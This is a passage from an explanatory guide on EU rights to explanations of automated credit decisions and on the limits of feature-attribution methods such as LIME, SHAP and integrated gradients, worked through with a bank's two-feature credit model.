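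In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the Court described the purpose as ensuring that the person can understand the decision and challenge it. Without waiting for complaints, the Austrian data protection authority applied the ruling in a March 2025 circular to the trade association for financial service providers about access requests in credit scoring (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

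### Trade secrets

Both agencies refused to disclose details, citing trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court accepted that such secrets deserve protection but held that a company cannot decide alone what to withhold. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case and can order full or partial disclosure.

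Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule because it fixes the result before anyone has weighed the competing interests. Protecting secrets also must not lead to refusing all information.

A company can often write a good explanation without revealing much confidential information. The refused applicant needs to know the 14%, the cut-off and the effect of changing either answer, but not the percentages for all four groups. A bank that buys its model should make sure the contract lets it pass the seller's confidential information to an authority or court. Otherwise it could have to breach either the contract or the GDPR.

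Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't mention trade secrets. A court would probably weigh the interests in the same way, since the right to an explanation would have no effect if a deployer could withhold everything as confidential.

### The right in consumer credit law

For loans, a third source is Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 that are not secured on a home. Under Article 18, consumers can ask for human intervention if a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

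The directive requires only that the assessment "involves" automated processing, so the bank owes this explanation however much its loan officer contributed. The applicant relies on the national law that implements the directive, and the details can differ between countries.

| | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer credit directive, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | Deployer | Organisation responsible for the data processing, such as the credit agency in SCHUFA | Lender |
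| Human involvement | The right applies with or without it | Real human influence can exclude the right | The right applies with or without it |
| What the person can learn | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision |
| Right to a review | No | Yes, where the decision rests on a contract or consent | Yes |
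| In practice since | 2 December 2027, for new or significantly changed systems | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 |

Article 86 may add little for someone who applied for a consumer loan, because the directive already gives them nearly everything in it. It matters more in areas without such a rule. Suppose software ranks job applicants and a recruiter seriously considers the ranking before rejecting someone. The GDPR's right may not apply because a person made the decision, and the directive does not cover hiring. Article 86 may then be the only one of the three rights that the candidate can use.

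### How much of the GDPR case law carries over?

BEUC argues that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also determines what Article 86 requires, because the GDPR and the AI Act both provide a right to an explanation and both use the word "meaningful". The similarity in wording is slight, since the GDPR refers to meaningful information about the logic involved, and Article 86 to meaningful explanations of a system's role and of a decision's main elements. BEUC's argument from purpose is better. Under Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which include the right under Article 85 to complain to a market surveillance authority.

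BEUC concludes from this that the explanation must help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data, missing validation or a lack of human oversight. That would turn a letter about one loan into something close to an audit report. The Act's phrase "the main elements of the decision" does not easily cover the quality of the training data, and the authority that receives the complaint can inspect the technical documentation itself. A court is more likely to adopt the CJEU's standard for how an explanation should read, and its requirement that the explanation describe what the organisation "actually applied", than BEUC's full list of contents.

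Günther and colleagues cite Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) among works on explainability in the AI Act, and Nannini (2024) among works that consider the Act and the GDPR together. The combined approach is more practical for someone drafting an answer, because an applicant who writes "Why did you refuse me?" will rarely cite an article of either law.

### The bank's answer

The bank can write one letter that satisfies all three rights, so it doesn't have to decide which one applies. It replies on 28 February 2028. The left column of the table, read from top to bottom, is the complete letter.

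| Sentence in the letter | Duty it meets | Record that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| On 14 February 2028 we refused your loan because our credit model estimated your risk of default at 14%, and we refuse at 10% or more. | All three: the result and its effect on the decision | Decision record: output, threshold and result |
| The model calculated this figure automatically, and a loan officer then confirmed the refusal. | AI Act: the system's role | Decision record: human action |
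| The model used two facts: your payments on existing debts were above 35% of your income, and you had missed a payment in the previous 12 months. | AI Act: main elements; GDPR: which data the bank used | Decision record: input values; technical documentation: definitions |
| Your application form gave an income of €2,400 a month and debt payments of €900, which is 37.5%. | GDPR: access to the data | Application form as read at 10:03 |
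| Your payment record showed a missed payment on 1 March 2027. | GDPR: access to the data | Stored copy of the payment record |
| Of 500 past borrowers with the same two answers, 70 fell at least 90 days behind within 24 months, which is how we arrived at 14%. | GDPR and consumer credit law: the logic | Technical documentation: training data |
| The other 430 did not, so the figure does not show that you would have fallen behind. | Consumer credit law: the risks of the processing | Technical documentation: training data |
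| We would have approved the loan if your debt payments had been €840 or less, or if you had not missed that payment. | GDPR: how different data would have changed the result | Version 4.2, run again with one answer changed |
| The missed payment will stop counting after 1 March 2028, but we would assess a new application on the facts and rules at that time. | None; it helps the applicant and states a limit | Definition of the feature |
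| If any of these facts is wrong, or if we should know something else about your situation, please tell us, and another loan officer will review the decision. | GDPR and consumer credit law: point of view and review | A new entry in the decision record |
| You can also complain to the data protection authority or to the financial supervisor. | GDPR and AI Act: complaints | List of competent authorities |

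The second sentence uses "confirmed" rather than "carefully reviewed" because the log cannot prove a careful review. Before sending the sentence about €840, an employee should run version 4.2 with the changed answer and confirm that the score is 8%.

The sentence about 1 March may be the most useful to the applicant, who could apply again within days, but none of the three laws clearly requires it. The second half of that sentence is also necessary, because applicants can misjudge how long advice holds. Günther and colleagues describe a loan applicant who follows the bank's advice for two years and wrongly assumes that it still holds, even though other facts about her have changed.

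### Two answers that fail

A bank with an attribution tool might send this instead:

> Your credit score was 14%. The factors contributing to this score were: missed payment +6, debt payments +4.

The numbers are correct if the method compares the applicant with someone who has two "no" answers and a risk of 4%. But the letter doesn't mention that comparison, the cut-off, the facts behind the factors or the loan officer. The applicant also can't tell what would have changed the decision. With lower debt payments, the score would have been 8% and the bank would have approved the loan. But an applicant reading the list would naturally guess that lower payments remove only 4 points and leave a score of 10%, which the bank still refuses. They might then not try to lower their debt payments, the one factor they could have changed.

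The other common answer is a general description:

> We use a modern statistical model that considers your financial situation, your payment history and other relevant factors. Our staff make the final decision.

Every refused applicant could receive this same letter. It resembles the broad outline that SCHUFA gave OQ, and it would not help an applicant notice a wrong date or income. It is also partly false, because version 4.2 uses no "other relevant factors". Its last sentence obscures how the bank decides, which is to refuse at 10% unless an officer steps in. Once corrected, a text like this could go in the notice that applicants receive before the bank scores them, where the GDPR requires a general description.

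## Computing a feature attribution, and what it does not show

The first of the two failed letters contained a **feature attribution**, which gives one number per feature for that feature's share in a single output. Here the numbers were +6 for the missed payment and +4 for the debt payments. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are widely used to calculate such numbers, and the bank's four percentages are enough to work through all three methods by hand.

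### LIME: fitting a straight line near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the idea that even a complicated model may behave simply close to one case. The method has four steps:

1. Create variations of the case by changing some of its features.
2. Run the model on each variation.
3. Give each variation a weight, which is higher the closer it is to the original case.
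4. Fit a linear model, usually with only a few features, to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the scores.

The refused applicant's case has only three variations, one without the debt problem, one without the missed payment and one without either. Suppose each change halves a case's weight, so the original counts 1, a case with one change ½ and the case with both ¼. The best-fitting line then gives the debt problem 4.7 points and the missed payment 6.7, and predicts a risk of 13.6% for the applicant, compared with the model's 14%. If all four cases count equally, the scores are 4 and 6 and the line predicts 13%.

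No straight line can match all four percentages, because the effect of each feature depends on the value of the other. Whoever runs the software chooses the weights, which determine where the line fits best.

With hundreds of features, LIME can't try every variation, so it draws a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this sampling adds uncertainty that users should not overlook.

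### SHAP: averaging over every order

SHAP removes the gap between 13.6% and 14%. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the applicant and a starting value.

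The calculation starts with a comparison applicant, here someone with two "no" answers and a risk of 4%. It replaces these answers with the real applicant's, one at a time, and measures how much each replacement adds to the risk. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results for each answer.

| Order | Debt payments | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments first | 4% to 6%: 2 points | 6% to 14%: 8 points | 10 |
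| Missed payment first | 8% to 14%: 6 points | 4% to 8%: 4 points | 10 |
| Average | 4 points | 6 points | 10 |

The general formula for the score of feature *i* is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all features, and *S* is a set of features that already have the applicant's values. *v(S)* is the output when only those features have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*. With two features, each fraction is ½, so the attribution for debt payments is ½ × (6 − 4) + ½ × (14 − 8) = 4.

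The scores and the starting value always add up to the model's output, here 4 + 4 + 6 = 14. This property is called **additivity**, local accuracy or completeness. Additivity alone does not single out one method, since the scores in either row of the table also add up to 10. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives the example of Saabas values, an older method for decision trees. They add up correctly but do not average over all orders, so they violate a second property, consistency. A consistent method never lowers a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every situation.

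Lundberg and Lee show that among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have both properties and also assign zero to absent features. However, their proof takes *v* as given. Different choices of *v* can produce different scores, and each set of scores is the only one that meets these conditions for its *v*.

In the example, high debt payments alone add 2 points, a missed payment alone adds 4, and having both adds another 4. SHAP's averaging splits this interaction equally between the two features. But solving either problem would remove all 4 of those points, so each feature's score understates the effect of solving that problem.

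### The same refusal with other reference data

The comparison applicant doesn't have to be someone with two "no" answers. Any choice of reference data gives a valid set of scores:

| Compared with | Starting risk | Debt payments | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither problem | 4% | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Someone with only the debt problem | 6% | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Someone with only the missed payment | 8% | 6 | 0 | 6 |
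| All 10,000 past loans, on average | 5.5% | 3.3 | 5.2 | 8.5 |

In the second row, the debt payments get 0 because the comparison applicant gave the same answer. A reader would probably conclude that debt had nothing to do with the refusal, but the bank would have approved the loan if the debt payments had been lower. The third row makes the missed payment look harmless in the same way.

The second row implies that the risk would have been 6% without the missed payment, and the third implies that it would have been 8% without the debt problem. Each row gives only one of these facts, and no row includes the 10% cut-off, which the bank could change without changing any of the scores.

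The scores of 4 and 6 cannot tell the applicant what to change, because a different model with different consequences has the same scores:

| Debt payments above 35% | Missed payment | Version 4.2 | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4% | 4% |
| Yes | No | 6% | 8% |
| No | Yes | 8% | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 14% | 14% |

Both models give the debt payments 4 points and the missed payment 6, measured against an applicant with neither problem. But if the debt payments were lower, the bank would approve the loan under version 4.2 and refuse it under the other model. An applicant who subtracts the scores from 14% gets the answer for the other model, which the bank doesn't use.

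### Interventional and conditional SHAP

When the reference data contain many cases, there are two ways to calculate *v(S)*. **Interventional SHAP** keeps the applicant's values for the features in *S* and fills in the others from the reference data, even if the combination is unrealistic. **Conditional SHAP** averages only over reference cases that share the applicant's values for the features in *S*.

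When only the debt answer is known, the interventional method keeps "yes" for debt and draws the other answer from all 10,000 past loans, 20% of which have a missed payment. The result is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 14 = 7.6%. The conditional method draws the other answer only from the 2,500 loans with high debt payments. Of these, 500 have a missed payment, which is also 20%, so the result is again 7.6%. The two methods agree here because the features are independent in the bank's data. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the methods agree only when the features are independent.

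Correlated features can change a feature attribution a lot. Suppose an analyst leaves a "moved recently" column, which version 4.2 doesn't use, in the data for the SHAP software, and that everyone with a missed payment, including the refused applicant, had moved recently, while nobody else had.

| Method | Debt payments | Missed payment | Moved recently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 3.3 | 5.2 | 0 |
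| Conditional | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The conditional version gives 2.4 points to an input that the model doesn't use, because knowing about the move provides the same information as knowing about the missed payment. This attribution can be useful for studying borrowers, but in a letter to the applicant it would be a false statement about version 4.2.

The interventional version avoids this mistake but runs the model on people who can't exist. If a model used both the number of missed payments and a yes/no answer for "any missed payment", the calculation would include someone with three missed payments and the answer "no". The training data contain no examples of what the model should return for such a person.

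*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses this weakness in a proof about two inputs that are always equal. The proof changes a model's output only for impossible combinations, in which the two inputs differ. This changes the model's SHAP scores but none of its predictions for real cases. A provider could try the same thing to hide a feature's influence.

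The name "SHAP" doesn't show which version someone used. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages, but several of their methods for calculating it assume independent features, which gives the interventional version.

### Exact and sampled scores

An exact calculation needs *v(S)* for every possible set of features. Two features have four such sets, and 30 features have more than a billion. Some kinds of model have shortcuts. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

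For other models, the software usually samples some of the feature sets and reference cases. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this with a regression like LIME's, but with weights that force the line through both the starting value and the model's actual output. In one set of experiments, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 100 reference cases and 500 sampled feature sets for each explanation.

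Sampling changes the scores even in the bank's example. A random 100 of the past loans might contain 66 people with neither problem, 18 with only the debt problem, 12 with only the missed payment and 4 with both. The scores would then be 3.4 and 5.4 instead of 3.3 and 5.2. That is harmless here, but in a model with 300 features, many scores may differ from each other by less than the sampling error, which makes their ranking unreliable. Exact calculation removes this error, but the scores still depend on the reference data.

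### Integrated gradients: adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients works for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly with the inputs. It starts from a single reference case, *x′*, and moves in a straight line to the case *x* that it is explaining. Along the way, it measures how steeply the output rises with each feature. A feature's score is its average slope multiplied by how far the feature moved:

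$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

A table with yes/no answers has no slopes, so the bank would first need a smooth version of it. The formula 4 + 2*d* + 4*m* + 4*dm* gives all four percentages, where *d* is the debt answer and *m* is the missed payment, each 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". The slope for debt is 2 + 4*m*, which averages 4 as *m* rises from 0 to 1 along the path. The slope for the missed payment, 4 + 4*d*, averages 6. These averages are the scores, and they are the same as SHAP's.

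But 4 + 2*d* + 4*m* + 4*d*²*m* also gives all four percentages, and with this formula the scores are 4.7 and 5.3. The two formulas agree for every possible applicant and differ only for in-between answers that nobody can give.

As with SHAP, the choice of reference case matters. Bilodeau and colleagues found that setting all features to zero generally worked worse than setting them to their minimum values, but that choosing the right reference case in advance required strong knowledge of the data and the model.

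Attribution methods often disagree on larger models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They trace much of this disagreement to choices that most users never see, such as the reference case and the path.

### Why a score can't show what happens after a small change

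The two models with scores of 4 and 6 are a small instance of a general result that Bilodeau and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2024. It applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. "Complete" means additive. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

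The proof is easiest to follow for a model that predicts default risk from monthly income alone. Because income is the only feature, completeness means its score must equal the applicant's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk.

1. Draw a curve on which the risk falls as income rises from €2,300 to €2,500, passing through 14% at €2,400.
2. Draw another on which the risk rises over the same range, also passing through 14% at €2,400.
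3. Outside this range, bend each curve up or down until its average over the reference data is 5.5%.
4. Income now gets 14 − 5.5 = 8.5 points in both models.

Someone who sees only the 8.5 can't tell whether a higher income would help or hurt the applicant. The theorem extends this to models with many features and to any two ways the output might respond to a feature near the applicant's value. No rule that uses the scores to choose between them can be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

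The result assumes that the feature takes a continuous range of values and that the reference data includes some values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the set of possible models is flexible enough to include the bent curves, as is true of ordinary neural networks. The theorem therefore doesn't cover version 4.2, which has only yes/no inputs, or a model that the reader already knows to be linear.

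This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in neural networks trained on eight standard data sets, including one on credit approvals. They used the attribution scores to guess whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments, though LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better on the simpler tabular data. These results weaken any objection from a provider that real training would never produce such awkward curves, although the experiments did not cover the tree-based models that are common in credit scoring.

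Other papers sometimes misreport this theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) summarises it as a result about complex models and adds its own result for very simple functions, where a single group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail. The paper proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the bank's example, the two features together would get all 10 points, which is correct but doesn't separate the two problems.

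Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of changing the input, running the model again and looking at the result. This can take many runs. In their example, about 20,000 are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether a model with ten features is sensitive to a 5% change. For version 4.2, three more runs cover every other possible applicant.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

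*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is **relevant** if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. In the bank's refusal, both features are relevant, because neither "yes" guarantees a refusal without the other.

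Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 |

When both answers are yes, the first guarantees an output of 1, so the second is irrelevant. With all four rows equally likely, the average output is 0.75. If the first input comes first in the calculation, it raises the average from 0.75 to 1. If it comes second, it lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel out, so the first input scores 0 even though it fully determines the result, and the irrelevant second input scores 0.25.

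Huang and Marques-Silva prove that an irrelevant feature can have the highest score. For any number of features above three, they construct a model and a case in which this happens. Their proofs assume yes/no features with all combinations equally likely, but Létoffé and colleagues show that the problem also occurs in models with continuous inputs and outputs.

The proofs do not establish how often this happens in practice. For example, of the more than four billion possible models with five yes/no features, they guarantee only that at least 14 can give a relevant feature a score of 0. Huang and Marques-Silva call such minimums "fairly loose", so the real number may be far higher.

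These examples are consistent with a correct calculation. The second input in the table does affect the output when the first is "no", as it is in half of the reference cases. SHAP measures an average difference from the reference data, while logical relevance concerns what guarantees one particular output. The results show that a score of 0 can't be relied on to mean "didn't matter", or a high score to mean "decided the case". This is still a serious problem, because a loan officer or an applicant would naturally read the scores that way.

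Létoffé and colleagues propose a corrected score in which *v(S)* is 1 if the features in *S* guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In their results, the average similarity between the resulting rankings and those of the SHAP software, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranges from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies flowers. Their claim of "essentially no correlation" between the rankings therefore overstates their results.

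The corrected score also doesn't show the applicant what to do. Each feature gets ½ for the bank's refusal. Each would also get ½ at a stricter bank that refuses anyone with either problem, where solving only one wouldn't help.

### Simple models, additive models and what a reader can conclude

Günther and colleagues ask what someone learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. The bank might be using any of the models that give this applicant 14%, and the SHAP scores rule out some of them. The explanation is **informative** if the remaining models allow fewer combinations of predictions for a random sample of other people. If they allow every combination that was possible before, someone learns nothing from the scores about how the model treats those people.

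Günther and colleagues prove that exact interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, a random sample will almost certainly contain no such cases. A deep enough tree can therefore isolate each sampled person in a tiny region of the feature space and assign them any prediction without affecting the applicant's scores. The result holds for any finite number of explanations.

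The scores become informative if the reader knows that the tree has a limited depth, because such a tree has only a limited number of boxes. An auditor who knows the limit can therefore learn something from scores that are uninformative to an applicant who doesn't.

This standard is strict because it counts only what the reader can rule out with certainty. A bank's training software is very unlikely to produce a tree that isolates people in this way. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probabilities for future work, and they stress that an informative explanation may still have no practical use.

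SHAP does best with **additive models**, in which the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. Interventional SHAP then recovers the terms exactly, except that it subtracts each term's average over the reference data:

$$\phi_j(x)=g_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)]$$

The second model in the earlier comparison is additive: it gives everyone 4 points, adds 4 for high debt payments and adds 6 for a missed payment. For an applicant with both problems, the attribution scores are 4 for debt and 6 for the missed payment when the reference is someone with neither. With the 10,000 past loans as reference data, they are 3 and 4.8, because a quarter of those borrowers have high debt payments and a fifth have a missed payment. With either reference, the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" is 4 for debt and 6 for the missed payment. Subtracting the scores gives the correct effect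 of changing each feature because the model has no interaction to split between them.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP can be uninformative even for additive models, if each term can be a tree of unlimited depth. The score gives a term's value only for this applicant. If an additive model used the exact debt ratio, the applicant could learn what a ratio of 37.5% contributes without learning what 35% would. The bank could solve this by showing the whole curve for each term, which doesn't require SHAP.

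### Which uses survive

SHAP correctly computes the quantity it defines, and even *The Attribution Impossibility*, which criticises rankings based on SHAP, accepts this. Sovrano and colleagues go further and rate exact SHAP 5 out of 5 both for excluding features that have no influence and for including those that do, compared with 2 out of 5 for LIME. That rating is hard to defend if "influence" means logical relevance in a single case, but easier if it means an effect on the average.

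Debugging is a good use of feature attribution because an engineer can check a suspicion raised by the scores. Suppose a credit model gives its highest scores to the date of the last letter from a debt collector. The engineer checks the data and finds that many of these letters went out after the borrower had defaulted. The model has learned from information that the bank won't have when someone applies. If the suspicion had been wrong, the engineer would have lost an hour. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to choose between models, improve an untrustworthy one and find out why a model should not be trusted.

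*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) uses SHAP to choose 20 features for a simpler credit model. It warns that SHAP may split importance between correlated features, or give one a positive score and the other a negative score. It therefore removes the lower-ranked feature of each highly correlated pair, unless that feature is among the top ten, and compares the accuracy of the models before and after. This comparison shows whether the selection works, even if some of the SHAP scores were misleading.

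Showing the scores to decision-makers is riskier. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) covers 3,735 instances of people working with AI and finds that explanations based on Shapley values made analysts more confident but no more accurate. The usual technical measures of explanation quality also poorly predicted how clear people found the explanations.

| Use | Does it survive? | Reason or condition |
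|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in data or code | Yes | Someone checks each suspicion against the data |
| Choosing features for a new model | Yes | Accuracy tests show whether the choice works |
| Showing that a model uses a feature | Yes, if its exact interventional score isn't 0 | An unused feature always gets 0 |
| Showing that a model ignores a feature | No | Positive and negative effects can cancel out |
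| Describing an additive model | Yes | The reader needs to know the reference data |
| Ranking the reasons for a refusal | Only for stated reference data | In the bank's example, other reference data reverse the order |
| Telling an applicant what to change | No | The bank can change the input and run the model instead |

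## When explanations change but decisions do not

In January 2029 the bank re-estimates its four percentages on newer loans, as planned in its technical documentation, and releases them as version 4.3. No percentage has changed by more than two points, so version 4.3 stays within the documented limits.

| Debt payments above 35% | Missed payment | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 | Decision under both |
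|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4% | 4% | Lend |
| Yes | No | 6% | 8% | Lend |
| No | Yes | 8% | 6% | Lend |
| Yes | Yes | 14% | 14% | Refuse |

The two versions refuse exactly the same people, but SHAP ranks the reasons differently. For someone with both problems, compared with someone who has neither, SHAP gave the debt payments 4 points and the missed payment 6 under version 4.2. Under version 4.3, high debt payments add 4 points on their own and 8 on top of a missed payment, so SHAP gives them the average, 6, and gives the missed payment 4. A bank that told these applicants their "main reason" for refusal would switch from the missed payment to the debt payments in January. The statement in the bank's letter that solving either problem would have led to approval is true under both versions.

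### Why the data may not settle it

The versions differ only in their predictions for people with exactly one of the two problems. In the bank's original data, 3,500 of the 10,000 borrowers had just one. With so many cases, a swap like this is unlikely to be chance, so borrowers have probably changed.

Now suppose the two features were strongly correlated, at about 0.9: 9,400 borrowers had neither problem, 500 had both, and only 50 had each problem alone. If three of the 50 with only the debt problem defaulted, and four of the 50 with only a missed payment, the default rates would be 6% and 8%. One more default in the first group and one fewer in the second would produce version 4.3 instead. A different random selection of training loans could easily cause that. Testing on another 1,000 loans wouldn't help much, because only about ten of them would fall into these two groups, and on average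 fewer than one of those ten would default.

Researchers call this **model multiplicity**, or the Rashomon effect, which means that several models fit the data about equally well but work differently inside. The effect is easier to see in larger models, because their training software often uses random subsets of the data. The random seed, the number that starts those random choices, can then determine which of the equally good models the bank gets.

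### Three properties that a ranking can't combine

*The Attribution Impossibility*, published in May 2026, turns this observation into a theorem about rankings of features. It defines three properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature the higher score.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training process could produce.
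- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness, or additivity, of SHAP scores.

No ranking has all three if training can produce one model that scores the first feature higher and another that scores the second higher. Versions 4.2 and 4.3 are enough for the proof:

1. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. Say it is the missed payment.
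2. A stable ranking must then put the missed payment first for version 4.3 as well.
3. A ranking that is faithful to version 4.3 must put the debt payments first, which contradicts step 2. Starting with the debt payments fails in the same way under version 4.2.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost immediately from the premise that both kinds of model exist. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that it is "trivially impossible" for one fixed ranking to agree with conflicting models. The result's practical importance depends on how often training produces such conflicts.

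A feature ranking becomes unstable under retraining when the features are both correlated and about equally important. The paper's experiments show that correlation alone is not enough, although its abstract suggests it is. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a US lender, the applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age had an importance score about three times as high. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar scores, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons between seeds.

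The paper ranks features by their average absolute score over many cases, whereas the bank's scores of 4 and 6 are for one applicant. The order of the two features also reverses when the scores are averaged. With the original mix of borrowers, the debt payments average 0.6 points under version 4.2 and 1.1 under version 4.3, while the missed payment averages 0.9 and then 0.5.

### The ratio for boosted trees

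The paper also estimates how lopsided the scores become. Its main formula covers boosted trees, a common kind of credit model in which the software builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors that the earlier ones left. Suppose two equally useful features have a correlation of ρ. The first tree picks one of them, perhaps by chance, and uses up the signal that they share. Only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other feature's variance is still new. If the two features divide the later splits in the same proportion, and if scores are proportional to splits, then:

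$$\frac{\text{score of the feature picked first}}{\text{score of the other feature}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.8, this ratio is 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8, so out of 100 splits the first feature would get about 74 and the other 26, even though the two features predict equally well.

Unlike the theorem, this formula depends on assumptions about how the trees behave, and the paper's measurements don't fit it well:

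| Correlation | Formula | Trees with one split | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |

The formula's predictions are far too high for strong correlations and too low for deep trees with weak correlations. The paper adds a correction for trees with one split and describes the bounds as "order-of-magnitude predictions". The proof checker Lean has verified both the theorem and the formula, but the formula's proof assumes as an axiom how splits are divided, so the verification doesn't show that real software divides them that way. A provider can rely on the theorem but shouldn't put "2.8" in its technical documentation.

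Making one model bigger doesn't solve the problem. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, a single large model with as many trees as a whole set of smaller models had the least reproducible scores of any method tested. Random forests should be less affected, because their trees don't build on each other, but *The Attribution Impossibility* derives that result without testing it.

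### How common are unstable rankings?

*The Attribution Impossibility* surveyed 77 public datasets and trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, using different seeds. It counted a pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 as unstable if more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. In total, 52 datasets (68%) had at least one unstable pair. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

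The survey counted a dataset if it had even one unstable pair of features, including a pair at the bottom of the list. The 68% figure is therefore not the share of datasets in which the "most important feature" changes, although the paper's introduction presents it that way. Datasets with many features also had many more chances to be counted. By the paper's own figures, a pair that only 5% of models would reverse has a 7.5% chance of counting as unstable, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs would probably be counted by chance. Twenty models also miss many borderline pairs, which is why the paper calls 68% a lower bound. The survey is good evidence that a model with dozens of features is likely to have some unstable pair, but the exact percentage means little.

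A simulation in the same paper is closer to the bank's problem. It used 25 models and 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43% would have received a different top reason depending on the model. The most common switch was between salary and bonus, and in those cases a letter that gave "income" as the reason would have been right under either model.

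### Testing for instability, and averaging it away

The paper's test needs at least five models. For each model, the bank subtracts one feature's score from the other's, then compares the average difference with its uncertainty:

$$Z=\frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

Here *d̄* is the average difference, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *M* is the number of models. If *Z* is below 1.96, the bank should treat the order as unreliable. Suppose three of five models resemble version 4.2, with a difference of +2, and two resemble version 4.3, with −2. The average is 0.4 and *Z* is about 0.4, so the bank shouldn't rank the two features.

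When *Z* is 1.96, the paper's formula estimates the share of models that reverse the order at 19% for five models and 35% for 25, because it divides *Z* by the square root of *M*, the number of models. The paper overstates what passing the test proves when it puts that share at no more than about 2.5% once *Z* reaches 1.96. The test checks whether the average difference is real. A bank usually wants to know whether the next model will show the same order, which it can estimate by counting the reversals.

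Another screen needs only one model and compares how often its trees split on each feature. On the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of all unstable pairs. Those figures don't support the paper's workflow, which treats a model with no flagged pairs as safe.

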